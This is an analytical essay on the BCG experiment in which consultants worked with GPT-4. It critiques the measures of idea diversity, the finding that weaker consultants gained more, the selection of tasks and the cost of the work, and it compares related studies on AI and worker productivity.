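The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* says that "AI proved surprisingly capable", while the 2026 version says that "the human-AI combination proved surprisingly capable". The later wording is more accurate, because the study graded only the combination.

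The researchers already had some of the material for the missing comparison. For the 2023 version of the paper, they asked ChatGPT the first shoe question in 100 separate sessions with no consultant involved. They used the replies to study how similar the ideas were, but did not report grades for them.

### Ideas that resembled one another

The researchers compared ideas by meaning rather than wording, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers split each consultant's answer to task 1 into single ideas, compared each idea with every idea from other people in the same group, and averaged the results for each person.

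The control group's ideas varied the most, those of consultants with GPT-4 varied less, and those from the 100 GPT-4 sessions without a consultant varied the least. Consultants therefore seem to have added some variety to GPT-4's ideas, though not enough to match colleagues working without it. Part of that variety may have come from differences in how they phrased their requests, since the 100 sessions all used the same prompt.

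Candelon and colleagues put the loss of diversity at 41%. That percentage depends on where the similarity scale starts, so the direction of the effect is more informative. They also found that ideas produced with AI overlapped very little with those produced without it (less than 10% similarity), and suggested that companies collect both kinds.

The lower variety of ideas matters more to a company than to any one employee. A consultant who submits ten good ideas loses nothing if a colleague submits nearly the same ten, but an employer collecting ideas from both has fewer to choose from. The company may still not end up with a worse product, because it needs only one excellent idea. As the authors noted, lower variety and a higher average grade do not show what happened to the best ideas.

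### Whether weaker consultants gained more

The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* divides the AI users into two halves by their grades on the assessment task, the drink exercise that everyone did without AI. In a much-quoted finding, the lower half improved by 43% and the upper half by 17%.

These figures compare people's grades on the shoe tasks with their own earlier grades on the drink exercise. They leave out the control group, so they do not measure the effect of GPT-4. Any difference in difficulty or grading between the two exercises would change both percentages.

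Another problem is regression to the mean. A grade on one exercise reflects both skill and luck, such as whether the grader was harsh or the person had an off day. The luck usually does not repeat, so even if nothing else changes, people chosen for low grades tend to do better next time and people chosen for high grades tend to do worse.

Luck alone could produce a pattern much like the published one. Two equally skilled consultants might, by chance, score 4.1 and 4.9 on the drink exercise, then both score 5.8 on the shoe tasks using GPT-4. The first would appear to have gained 41% and the second 18%, although GPT-4 helped them equally. The actual differences in grades surely reflected some skill as well, so the true gap between the halves may be smaller than the published one, but not zero.

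Comparing each half of the AI users with control participants who had similar assessment grades would settle most of this. Regression to the mean and any difference between the exercises would affect both groups equally, so any remaining gap would be due to GPT-4. The published comparison covers only the AI users.

Candelon and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 dramatically reduced the spread in performance. They compared grades on the assessment with grades on the main tasks, using GPT-4 as the grader for consistency. But the assessment had five questions and the main exercise had 18. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, so the spread would probably have narrowed without AI too.

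The randomised groups show no such narrowing, and AI users' scores were, if anything, more spread out. In the human grades from the 2026 version, the standard deviation of quality scores was 0.45 in the control group, 0.52 in the GPT + overview group and 0.61 in the GPT only group. These figures don't support the idea that GPT-4 made everyone's work about equally good, though it could still have reduced the differences due to skill while adding new ones, for example between people who used it well and people who used it badly.

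The main text of the 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* drops the 43% and 17% figures but still concludes that the lower half gained most. It also acknowledges that other research is divided. In a study of customer support, the gains went mainly to less skilled workers, and in a study of law exams, the strongest students did worse with AI. But among small-business owners in Kenya, AI advice helped high performers and tended to harm low performers.

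### What the choice of tasks implies

The researchers chose the 18 tasks because GPT-4 did well on them in pretests. The experiment is therefore a good test of how much AI helps when a company already knows that the work suits AI, but it cannot measure how much of a consultant's work does.

Estimating GPT-4's effect on a consultant's whole job requires knowing how much working time goes to tasks where it helps, how much goes to tasks where it does harm, and the size of each effect. The experiment measured the effects on one set of tasks and on one business case, but not how consultants divide their time between the two kinds of work. A consultant who spends a tenth of the week on work like the shoe project would gain far less overall than one who spends half the week on it. "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" describes having only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities as an inherent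 limitation, and says real projects are likely to include both kinds of work.

In ordinary work, people must also decide when to use a tool like GPT-4. In the experiment, the researchers had sorted the tasks beforehand, and nearly everyone with access used it. The researchers caution that where use is optional, early adopters are more often male and confident with technology, so the benefits may be less evenly shared.

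No one repeated the tasks with a newer model for the 2026 version, so even the revised figures describe GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. A better model would probably produce better drafts, but how much consultants gained would also depend on how they used those drafts.

### The complaint about cost

*Quality is subjective; cost is not*, a blog post from the supply-chain software company Lokad, attacks the 2023 working paper for measuring quality without cost. Its author argues that a business should care about the quality it gets for its money, so work almost as good as a consultant's might be the better purchase at a tiny fraction of the price. The post compares a consultant's salary of $200,000 with $145 for a year's worth of consulting work by ChatGPT, a figure that ChatGPT itself produced and that the author concedes is not scientific.

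The post also objects that the researchers gave consultants a chat tool but did not test a system built by software engineers that could draw on BCG's records of past projects and do the work with little human help.

The complaint that the researchers published no costs is valid, but they did measure time, which is most of the cost of a consultant. At Lokad's salary figure and 2,000 working hours a year, the 21 minutes that AI users saved before the last task were worth about $35. If GPT-4 is anywhere near as cheap as the post supposes, including costs would strengthen the case for using it on these tasks.

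The objection about automation is harder to answer because the experiment had no group of answers from GPT-4 alone. If GPT-4 alone would have scored as well as the consultants using it, a company could have saved much more than 21 minutes. The best reply is that the researchers set out to study what happens when professionals get a chat tool, a question employers faced in 2023. Full automation also has a danger, since in the business case a system that sent out GPT-4's first answers unchecked would have recommended the wrong brand.

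### Comparison with other studies

The closest comparison is an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 791 employees in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The researchers, four of whom had co-written the BCG study, randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

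People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. This supports the main BCG result in a different company, with problems that were more realistic because they came from the participants' own business units. But the work was again early-stage product development, so the experiment adds little evidence about other kinds of work. It also had no condition in which AI worked alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues examined the stages of the process and found that AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with and did not make them better at picking the best one.

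In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science tasks of nearly the opposite kind. They designed three problems that lay outside a general consultant's expertise and that ChatGPT could not solve without human input at several steps. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training. The control group received 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each person worked on two problems, with 90 minutes for each.

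The group with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction, measured relative to the performance of professional data scientists. Compared with the shoe tasks, these gains are better evidence that people and AI can achieve something together that neither would alone, because pasting the question into ChatGPT would not have been enough.

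The gains seem to have lasted only while the consultants had access to ChatGPT. When they later answered technical questions without it, the group that had used ChatGPT did no better than the control group, and was worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. Dropout also makes the size of the gains less certain than in the BCG shoe experiment. The abstract gives a sample of 573, while the introduction describes a trial of 986 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the comparison would be biased.

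Neither experiment tracked the work through the rest of the company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this for software, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because it assumes that the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

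After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks partly on their own, programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton traced the gap to code review, which took longer and led to more comments and revisions.

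MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a separate study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but they started or contributed to only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

The shoe experiment ended before any such bottleneck could appear. In a real company, a manager would have to read the extra memos, check the market analysis and decide which shoe to make. If that took longer because there was more to read, or because errors were harder to spot in polished writing, the manager's extra work would offset some of the time the consultants saved.
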